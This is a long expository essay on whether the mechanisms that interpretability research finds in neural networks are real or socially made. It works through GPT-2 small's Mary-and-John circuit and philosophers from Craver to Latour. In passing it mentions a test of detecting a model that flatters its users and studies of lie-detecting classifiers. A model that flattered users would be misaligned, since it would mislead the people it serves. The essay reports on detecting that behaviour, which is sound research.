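# How far a trained model's mechanisms can be known apart from its developers' descriptions

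## What a trained network contains and what is said about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. The mechanism behind a network's behaviour is the set of parts that produce it, including what each part does and how they fit together. Philosophers of science use the word in roughly this sense. Anyone who has a network's files can record every number it computes. Most of what people claim to know about networks, however, comes from descriptions by those who built or studied them, in which a network "plans", "knows" a fact or has a "workspace".

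Mechanistic interpretability is the field that produces these descriptions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand. A reader who has only the translation cannot tell which parts of it came from the network and which the researchers added.

### Weights, activations and training

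Training sets a network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values its units take as it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, chooses an architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), a large set of examples and a measure of error. For a language model, the error is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in a text. The training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, then moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this for as long as the developer can afford. Nobody writes a rule of grammar or a list of capitals into the network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,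 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Networks do not have to be opaque in this way. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a small network for the video game Breakout whose weights were written directly, without training, by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, most of them tiny. Two AI models were given the weights and the rules of the game but were not allowed to run the network. Each translated it back into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had written the weights from a plan, which the two models could then recover.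 The approach works badly for tasks where nobody can state a plan. The networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape.

### Why the full list of weights is not an explanation

A network's output for any input can always be explained by writing down, in order, every multiplication and addition that produced it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. It is useless to a human reader because it is far too long and gives no information about the next input.

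Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same complaint from neuroscience. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, and although researchers can inspect every one, nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they grasped how it works. They attribute this to how little the trained network can be compressed. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable noughts and crosses, but no one has found a short set of rules for judging a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well has to contain whatever a short set would leave out. They allowed that someone might one day find a useful intermediate language, and interpretability research is mostly a search for one.

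AI systems that read weights have not removed the problem so far. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports a result by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises another test, in which Astra had to spot which of two small language models tended to flatter its users. It failed all four times from the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which are a kind of activation. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the way human researchers work, which is to run the network and watch what happens.

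### The tools, and one sentence to try them on

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it does this, using thousands of sentences with the same pattern. The model scores the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measures accuracy on the next word itself and reports 79.7%.

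To explain the behaviour an interpreter (whoever publishes an account of a model's mechanism) first has to cut the network into pieces. Single units are a poor choice, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpreters therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many units that they treat as one meaningful item. A popular way to find them is the sparse dictionary, a second and smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder φ turns a list of activations *a* into a much longer list, and its decoder ψ tries to rebuild *a* from that longer list. Training minimises, averaged over many inputs,

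‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The left-hand term is the rebuilding error. The right-hand term penalises every nonzero entry in the long list so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers hope that each entry will then match one thing a person could name.

The rebuilding is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, run on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on choices the interpreter makes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so it is hard to call either one the network's own list of parts.

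A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that an interpreter believes produces some behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentence consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

Ablation is one of two operations that test whether a component matters. It switches the component off or holds it at a constant value. Zero, the obvious constant, is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and instead used the component's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average removes information about which name a head is passing on but preserves the fact that it is passing on a name.

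Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" and inserting activations from the same prompt about Italy. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

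### Four claims about Mary and John

Descriptions of mechanisms tend to combine several claims. The Mary and John sentence can be used to distinguish four of them, each stronger than the one before.

A causal claim says that changing certain components changes the output in a stated way. For example, Mary's lead over John falls sharply when what a few late attention heads send to the output is replaced with what they send for a sentence with other names. Anyone with the weights can check this, but it doesn't establish what the heads are for. The claim is also limited to that particular intervention. When Wang and colleagues ablated those heads completely, the lead dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model's refusal of harmful requests. An intervention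 that changes how often a model refuses shows that intervening there has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that the interpreter has found *the* refusal mechanism.

A content claim is a claim that a component stands for something. Wang and colleagues claim that one signal inside GPT-2 small stands for the place in the sentence where "John" first appears, and that this signal steers later heads away from that place. A drop in Mary's lead isn't enough to establish this, because a signal standing for the name "John" would also produce one. So they varied the place and the name separately. Patching in activations from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different place produced a drop at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the next heads along. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same place produced a drop less than 8% as large. This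 is good evidence that the signal at this point in the network stands for the place rather than the name, although a second, weaker signal further along does stand for the name.

An algorithm claim says that the network carries out a particular series of steps. Here the proposed steps are:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

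This goes beyond the content claim because a signal about John's position could serve many different procedures. It also depends on the level of detail examined. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reanalysed the sentence with sparse dictionaries and found that GPT-2 small handles "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" differently. When Mary comes second, the network uses a feature for a name that follows "and", which cannot help when Mary comes first. Both orders follow the same algorithm at the level of the three steps, but there seem to be two algorithms at the level of features.

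A cognitive label applies a word from human psychology or neuroscience to a mechanism. Wang and colleagues found causal evidence that certain heads lower the score of the correct name, and speculated that these heads might help the model "hedge". They rightly put the word in quotation marks, because it adds a purpose, protection against being badly wrong, that they did not test. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) raises the same worry about the more loaded word "deception", which can bring in assumptions about intent that the evidence does not support.

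Labels can also mislead about behaviour. If GPT-2 small *understands* who is getting the drink, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle should not matter, since it would not confuse a human reader. If the network removes repeated names, the addition should matter a lot, because both names are now repeated. When Wang and colleagues added such sentences, the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%. The weakness therefore follows from the three-step algorithm but not from the label. However, the three steps do not explain why the model still favoured Mary in the other 77% of cases, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

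Researchers often use evidence for one of these claims to support a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call their work a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes". Lin and Liu make the general point that "validation is not identification", since a description can pass tests that a different description would also have passed.

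### Who is speaking, and what independence would mean

OpenAI trained GPT-2, but researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley, described how it handles Mary and John. They could do so because GPT-2 is an open-weight model, meaning its weights are public. Often only the developer can interpret a closed model, and outsiders have to take the developer's experiments on trust. But outside interpreters can be just as attached to a particular explanation as developers.

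A claim about a mechanism can be independent of its source in three different ways, and they do not always go together.

*Other people reach the same result.* *VISIT* (2023) ran the same sentence through the same model and found heads that promote "Mary", as Wang and colleagues had. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the second party already knows the answer. An AI system asked to analyse the circuit may be remembering the paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a reply in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by citing the published work and later tutorials, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

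*Other methods find the same mechanism.* Wang and colleagues relied on interventions, while *VISIT* translated each head's output into the words it makes more or less likely. The 2024 sparse-dictionary study used a third technique, and its results closely agree with the original account at the level of attention heads. Two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error by accident, but the papers that use them can still share a vocabulary. *VISIT* took the term "Name Mover Heads" from Wang and colleagues' paper.

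*The claim holds under a neutral label.* Renaming the "Name Mover Heads" "group A" doesn't change the causal claim about them. The claim about the position signal also holds, because the signal can be described as one that changes when the first "John" moves and hardly changes when another name replaces "John". Without the word "hedge", however, the only claim left is that some heads lower a score.

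Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, in effect tested this last kind of independence. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, every weight of a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes, without telling it the classes. Claude found that the outputs fall into two groups and correctly identified them as vehicles and animals. Ahmed then shuffled the order of the outputs, which doesn't change how the network works. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it kept naming the individual outputs by the standard order of that well-known dataset. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong, with cars and trucks misnamed as deer and horses. This was a single run by a single author, but in it the grouping came from the weights and the names came from Claude's memory of the dataset. Before the shuffle, nobody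 could have distinguished these two sources by reading Claude's answer.

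## The philosophical case that mechanisms are real whatever they are called

In Ahmed's experiment, the weights determined the two groups of outputs, and the wrong names Claude gave to individual outputs did not change those groups. Realists about mechanisms think science is usually like this. In their view, a mechanism has its parts and produces its effects whether or not anyone describes it, and a description is right or wrong depending on how well it matches the mechanism. The philosophers who developed this view wrote mostly about cells, brains and electrons.

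Nobody doubts that a neural network has weights and does arithmetic with them, but people disagree about whether anything at a higher level, such as a circuit, a feature or a step in an algorithm, is just as real or only a convenient way of talking.

### Entities and activities

Much of the current discussion starts from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. One of its examples is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose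 activity nobody can specify is a gap in the explanation.

This definition doesn't mention the investigator. It is also looser than it appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions and instead describe how scientists use the word.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the definition to a network that classifies images. The starting condition is the image plus the stored weights. The activities include sliding small filters across the image and setting negative values to zero, and the finishing condition is a probability for each class. A strict mechanist could object that this leaves out the physical parts, because a network is a specification of arithmetic and the computer running it usually has no separate physical object for each unit.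 Rabiza replies that such an account is a "mechanism sketch", Piccinini and Craver's term for an explanation that omits some structural detail. A sketch seems good enough here, because ablating an attention head has the same effect on any chip that runs the model correctly.

### Causes

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) supplies the account of causation that most of these writers use. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least under some background conditions. A barometer needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the needle is not a cause of the storm. Woodward is strict about what counts as an intervention:

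- It sets the value of X and overrides whatever normally controls X.
- It can affect Y only by way of X.
- It has no correlation with other causes of Y.

Patching meets the first condition better than almost any intervention in biology. A researcher can set an activation to an exact value, whatever the earlier layers computed, and repeat the run as often as needed. The second condition is harder to meet because an activation may carry several pieces of information, and patching replaces them all at once. This is why Wang and colleagues had to vary the place and the name separately.

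Woodward also makes causal claims relative to a choice of variables. Once the interpreter has chosen the variables, whether one causes another doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the interpreter has to choose them, and a network comes with no list of variables above the level of its units.

### Parts, tested on one attention head

A process can depend on things that aren't part of its mechanism. If your heart stops, you can't do a crossword, but nobody thinks the heart is part of the mechanism for solving crosswords. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposed a test for separating a mechanism's working parts from the other things the process depends on. The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* gives the test's two conditions. The component must be part of the whole, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that intervening on the component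 changes what the whole does and intervening on what the whole does changes the component.

Some late attention heads in GPT-2 small promote "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

1. *Is it a part?* Yes. The model adds up the outputs of its components, and it computes the score for each possible next word from the total.
2. *Does changing the head change the behaviour?* Yes. Patching in the head's output from a sentence with other names lowers Mary's lead over John.
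3. *Does changing the behaviour change the head?* If the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John". The heads in this group attend mostly to whichever name occurs once, so the head's attention should move from "Mary" to "John".

The head passes, but applying the test takes judgment. Other heads take over when someone ablates the whole group, so a person who tried only that experiment might conclude that the ablated heads hardly matter. Woodward's framework can handle this by distinguishing a direct effect, measured while everything else stays fixed, from a total effect, measured while the rest of the network is free to respond. The ablated heads have a large direct effect and a small total effect, so anyone making a claim about them needs to say which effect they mean.

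The third step is also very easy to pass, because changing one word of the input alters almost every later activation, including those that have nothing to do with names. The step rules something out only if the interpreter has predicted a particular change, such as attention moving from one name to the other.

According to The Brains Blog, Baumgartner and Casini raised a more basic objection in 2017, that mutual manipulation is impossible. Woodward's interventions require two variables that an experimenter can change independently, and nobody can change a whole independently of its own parts. In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with a revised account, in which something counts as a component if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation,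 and Demarcation*, deny that the revision removes the confusion.

The revised version seems to avoid the original problem for networks. The input words, the head's output and the score for "Mary" are three separate variables, computed one after another, so ordinary interventions can test each link. But the revised version doesn't provide a useful boundary, because most of a network lies between its input and its output. An interpreter still has to decide how large an effect must be before a component belongs in the circuit.

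### From manipulating something to believing in it

The tests so far show that one thing makes a difference to another. Realists also need a reason to think that the things they describe exist. Ian Hacking gave a famous one in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Physicists searching for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that anything a physicist can spray is real. Theories of the electron had changed several times, but the physicists were using electrons as tools to investigate something else, so he was more confident in electrons than in any theory of them. Philosophers call this position entity realism.

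Manipulation is weaker evidence that something is real in a network than in the physics Hacking described. Rabiza reports that turning up particular features from a sparse dictionary changes a language model's output in predictable ways, which resembles spraying. But a physicist can't spray something that doesn't exist, whereas a researcher can add any list of numbers to a network's activations, even a random one, and the output may well change. Manipulating a feature is therefore evidence that the feature is real only if it has a specific effect that other changes of the same size lack. Using the feature to find out about something else is stronger evidence, and closer to what impressed Hacking. Wang and colleagues did this when they used changes in the position signal to work out what the later heads respond to.

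In 1981 William Wimsatt set out a criterion for what is real: agreement between independent methods, which he called robustness. Suppose three methods each have a one in ten chance of detecting a part that isn't there. If their errors are independent, all three will make the same false detection about once in a thousand cases. If a shared flaw causes the error, all three will make it in one case in ten. Wimsatt warned that researchers often mistake methods that share a flaw for independent ones.

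Interpretability researchers can make this mistake. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, points out that using a sparse dictionary assumes that features are rarely active and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Ten dictionaries that find the same feature therefore share both assumptions. Agreement between a dictionary and a patching experiment, as with the late heads in GPT-2 small, is stronger evidence because patching a whole attention head requires neither assumption.

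In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), Roy Bhaskar distinguished the things science studies, which he called its intransitive objects, from the theories, models and concepts that scientists produce and revise, which he called its transitive objects. Sound travelled in the same way before anyone had a theory of it. He argued that experiments make sense only if the things they study exist independently of theories, since experimenters arrange unusual conditions to learn about something that also operates outside the laboratory. He also held that a mechanism can exist without producing a visible effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a fair example, because their capacity to take over was in the weights all along but showed only when someone switched off the heads they replace.

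A realist can therefore accept that interpreters' vocabulary is a social product and still hold that the network's properties don't depend on it. But Bhaskar's distinction doesn't settle how to divide the network into parts. It guarantees that descriptions of GPT-2 small can be wrong about something that exists independently of them, and the only uncontested candidate is the weights and the arithmetic performed with them.

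### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what methods of this kind can recover when the right answer is known. They treated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, as if it were a brain, using a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, from its transistors and adding circuits up to the instructions it runs. Its "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

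They then applied standard neuroscience techniques. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. They looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen. They also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, tested which regions' activity predicted activity elsewhere, and compressed all the recordings into a few underlying patterns.

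Each technique produced the sort of result that neuroscientists publish. Some transistors were essential for one game and unnecessary for the other two. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to depend on, and Jonas and Kording point out that none of them is a dedicated "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors tracked screen brightness, although this reveals little about how the chip produces the picture. The compressed patterns matched a few real signals, including the chip's clock. But the analyses didn't recover the organisation that an engineer would describe.

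The causal claims in this study are true. Removing that transistor does stop Donkey Kong. The transistor would probably also pass Craver's test, since it is part of the chip, removing it changes the behaviour, and its activity presumably differs from game to game. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor is for this game because the game needs it. Tests that show a part belongs to a mechanism therefore don't establish what the part does.

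The study is awkward for realists but does not refute them. It shows that methods can miss a mechanism, which presupposes that the mechanism exists. The methods were also fairly crude. Jonas and Kording removed single transistors without a hypothesis about what they did, whereas Wang and colleagues built pairs of sentences to separate one hypothesis from another. However, engineers could use the chip's known design to correct the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor", and a trained network has no such design.

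Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, answer the related worry that biology is a poor model for AI research because biologists still don't understand the brain. Network researchers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, they can perform any experiment with complete precision, and they can build networks that are easier to study. But Jonas and Kording had that kind of knowledge and control too, with a complete wiring diagram and a perfect simulation, and they still lacked a good way to form hypotheses above the level of the transistor.

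### Patterns above the arithmetic

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers an account of what it means for something above the lowest level to be real. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule determines everything that happens, yet a five-cell shape called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without working through every cell, and will be right unless it runs into something. Similarly, we have complete knowledge of a network's lowest level but still have to ask what is real above it.

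Dennett's criterion is compression. A pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data point by point, whether or not anyone has found it. The description can have exceptions as long as it still saves space:

length of the pattern + length of the list of exceptions < length of the full list

A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars, with nine flipped at random, a rule for the bars plus a list of the exceptions describes the picture in far fewer bits. The rule is short, and ten bits are enough to locate each flipped dot, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. The bars are real even though the picture doesn't match them perfectly. If half the dots are flipped at random, no rule about bars saves any bits, and the pattern is gone.

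Dennett's view explains how the three steps for the Mary and John sentence can be a real pattern in GPT-2 small despite their exceptions. Two people can also find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and another complicated with few. Dennett saw no further fact about which one is real, a consequence of his view that many realists dislike.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a similar trade-off for choosing between explanations of a network. They score an explanation *E* as

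hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if any small edit lowers the score, either by fitting the data worse or by adding complications that don't pay for themselves. This is a good defence against stories that their authors can patch to fit any result. It doesn't guarantee a single winner, because a score can have several peaks with very different explanations on each. The paper opens with a case in which two groups published mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model.

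The weights determine a component's function even less directly. Machamer and colleagues described functions as roles in a context that is "taken to be important, vital, or otherwise significant", and Craver later argued that the investigator's perspective partly determines a component's function. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and adds weight to the body. Physiologists call pumping its function because they want to explain circulation, but their interest in circulation doesn't determine whether or how the heart contributes to it.

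The heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name are a clear example of how a mechanism's description depends on what is being explained. Someone explaining how the model gets the name right will call them interference, while someone explaining how it avoids large errors across all kinds of text might call them useful. The two can agree on every measurement. Training may offer a standard that depends less on the interpreter, since a head's function could be defined as whatever it did that reduced error during training. But that is a claim about the model's history, which an interpreter with only the final weights can't check directly.

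### Four applications to AI

Recent philosophical work on interpretability draws on this stock of ideas, but its authors disagree about how much realism a network supports.

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, by breaking it into functional parts, locating them and then rebuilding what they find. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found units that respond to curves and traced the connections backwards through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Simple line detectors feed into detectors for longer lines and early curves, which feed into the curve units.

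They also considered a rival explanation, that the units respond to particular curved objects instead of curves in general. Using artificial images, they found that the units respond to curves whatever their colour and whether or not they are filled in. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of an equivalent circuit by hand, following only the description, and its responses to the same images were very similar to those of the original units. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would very probably have failed if it were false.

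The rebuild shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show by itself that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because another design might have given similar responses. The evidence that it does comes from the connections the researchers read from the trained weights. Together, the rebuild and the connections make a strong argument, but curve detection is an unusually favourable example because it happens early in the network and vision scientists already had words for most of the parts.

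Rabiza uses the same example and adds Anthropic's work on a small language model, in which researchers decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 dictionary features. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Rabiza considers this a successful decomposition. But the rating measures how easily a person understands a feature, and a person could easily understand a feature that the model never uses. Rabiza is more cautious than the other authors about what a network ultimately is, and argues mainly that there are good reasons to treat networks as mechanisms and that doing so is fruitful.

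*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the strongest position. It holds that a network that has learned to handle new inputs already contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which interpreters extract. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations. Two networks could sort the same lists correctly by different methods, and a behaviourally faithful explanation of one would then be behaviourally faithful to both.

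Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the ur-explanation by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue first that networks predict new data so well that their internal structure must correspond to something in the world. Second, they argue that if an interpreter's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

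Both applications give some support to the idea that networks contain structure. Neither establishes a unique explanation, since two different explanations might each predict the activations well. The authors also concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, that a "close match" depends on a chosen level and measure of precision, and that the statistical tests in current use may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. They offer no argument for the conjecture that people could understand the ur-explanation if they found it. A network might rely on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp, in which case its mechanism would be real but have no usable description. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect this, because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar systems.

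In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a model has a "One True Decomposition". They think it may not be a problem when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, though researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the correct features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

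This position keeps much of realism, because a decomposition that supports intervention has to get the causes right. The disagreement with Ayonrinde and Jaburi matters most when two decompositions conflict. Two accounts can both be correct at different levels of detail, as when one treats "animal" as a single feature and another splits it into "dog", "cat" and "horse". But if they differ on whether the network carries out a certain step on a certain input, they can't both be right, even if they serve different purposes.

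Williams and colleagues also separate two things that interpreters tend to run together under the word "feature". The vehicle is the pattern of activation inside the network, and the content is whatever the pattern stands for. Realism about vehicles is easy to defend. Content needs further evidence, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out three conditions for it, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern *h* to represent a property *Z*:

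- *h* carries information about *Z*, so that someone could train a classifier to read *Z* from *h*.
- The network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network do worse at tasks that depend on *Z*.
- *h* can be wrong about *Z*, so that patching in activations from another input makes the network treat the present input as having *Z* when it doesn't.

The position signal in GPT-2 small does well on the second and third conditions, because patching in a different position misleads the later heads in the predicted way. Other claims have failed the second. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) described classifiers that could tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised badly and objected that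 a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark later built better datasets and used interventions to test whether the activations affect the model's answers. Asking whether the model uses the state led to this experiment, after the word "knows" hadn't helped anyone decide what to measure.

### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

The best-known alternative to these views is in Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen held that science aims at theories that are correct about what people can observe, and that scientists can accept and work with such a theory without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. He also held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that whether the answer is good depends on what contrast the person asking has in mind and what they consider relevant.

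The point about contrasts is plainly right for networks. GPT-2 small chose "Mary" rather than "John" because it removed the repeated name, but the three steps don't explain why it chose "Mary" rather than "the". A realist can accept that the question determines which causes are relevant, because what those causes are still depends on the network.

Van Fraassen also replied to the no-miracles argument, saying that successful theories are no more surprising than mice that run from cats, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. His reply applies especially well to neural networks, since training selects for low error. A network predicts text well because its developer trained it to, and it might do so with a large collection of shortcuts as easily as with an internal theory of the world. Published explanations of networks are also selected, since researchers are less likely to write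 up the ones that fail.

Realists usually answer that selection explains why the surviving theories have succeeded so far, but not why a particular theory goes on to succeed at something nobody used to select it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of success fruitfulness and compare it to a network's performance on data held back from training. The three-step account succeeded in this way on the sentences that mention Mary an extra time, which fall outside the pattern Wang and colleagues used to build it.

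Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable also applies less readily to networks than to physics. His examples of the unobservable were things like electrons, but anyone can read every activation in an open-weight model and rerun the model to see what would have happened under a different value. An explanation that fits all the observations therefore has to fit the intermediate values as well as the outputs, under every intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* reserves the word "mechanistic" for explanations that refer to real entities, which would appear to exclude anyone who agrees with van Fraassen, even though such a person could run the same patching experiments and report the same causal results.

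The two sides disagree about claims concerning algorithms and content. Suppose two lists of steps fit every activation and every intervention equally well. A follower of van Fraassen can use whichever is more convenient. A realist who thinks the network runs only one of them has to name a further fact about the network that decides between them, and it can't be a fact about the weights or activations, since both lists fit those.

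## The argument that descriptions are socially made, and studies of how AI is described

When two lists of steps fit a network equally well, researchers still tend to settle on one. Sociologists of science study how this happens. They first studied hormone laboratories and bicycles, and found that people make many decisions before a measurement becomes an accepted fact, including which words to use, which objections to answer and when to stop arguing.

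The argument that descriptions are socially made can support a weak thesis, that people choose the labels and could have chosen others, or a strong one, that no mechanism exists apart from the practice of describing it. Realists can accept the weak thesis, as Bhaskar did when he treated scientific concepts as human products, but they must reject the strong one.

### How a claim loses its qualifications

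In the mid-1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, much as an anthropologist would. He couldn't follow the chemistry in the laboratory's papers, so he looked at their grammar. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted the scientists' statements into five types by how many qualifications surrounded the central claim. The examples on the right are invented, and concern the attention heads that promote "Mary" in GPT-2 small.

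| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, often at the end of a paper or in private | "Perhaps some heads copy names." |
| 2 | A claim with a comment on the state of the evidence | "Some evidence suggests that these heads copy names, but it is limited." |
| 3 | A claim attached to a source | "A 2022 paper reported that these heads copy names." |
| 4 | A plain assertion, as in a textbook | "These heads copy names." |
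| 5 | An assumption nobody bothers to state | "We ablated the name-copying heads." |

Scientists try to move their own claims down this table, while their rivals try to move them back up. In one conversation Latour recorded, two scientists each questioned something the other treated as settled. The first described an experiment in which something appeared to block the hormone LH. The second objected that melatonin also inhibits LH, so the experiment might only be measuring melatonin. The first answered that he didn't believe the melatonin data, at least "not in my system".

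Grammar is an imperfect guide to how firmly people believe a claim. Latour and Woolgar point out that adding a reference can weaken a claim by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or strengthen it by showing that the writer didn't make it up.

Latour and Woolgar's main example is TRF, a substance that the laboratory helped to identify. In January 1968, the scientists knew that the structure they were working out might be an artefact of their methods. By January 1970, they regarded TRF as a natural object they had discovered. Latour and Woolgar conclude that "out-there-ness" is a consequence of scientific work, not its cause. While the argument continued, nobody could settle it by pointing to the real structure of TRF, because that was what they were arguing about. People said that the structure had settled the argument only after it was over.

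This is good advice for historians, who shouldn't explain the end of a dispute by assuming that the winners were right. But the structure of TRF could still have influenced the dispute, because a molecule can affect an instrument even if nobody knows what the molecule looks like. *Latour's Prosaic Science* counts Latour among the anti-realists, though he and Woolgar deny wanting to say that facts or reality don't exist. Latour later insisted in *Do You Believe in Reality* that the study of science had added reality to science, "not withdrawn any".

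The two sides disagree most clearly about repetition. The Salk scientists sometimes dismissed a single peak on a chart as noise, but if it came back under independent conditions, they said a substance was there. Wimsatt would call the repetition evidence for the substance. Latour and Woolgar describe it as the way the scientists produced an "object", by laying several documents on top of one another. Their description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why some peaks come back and others don't.

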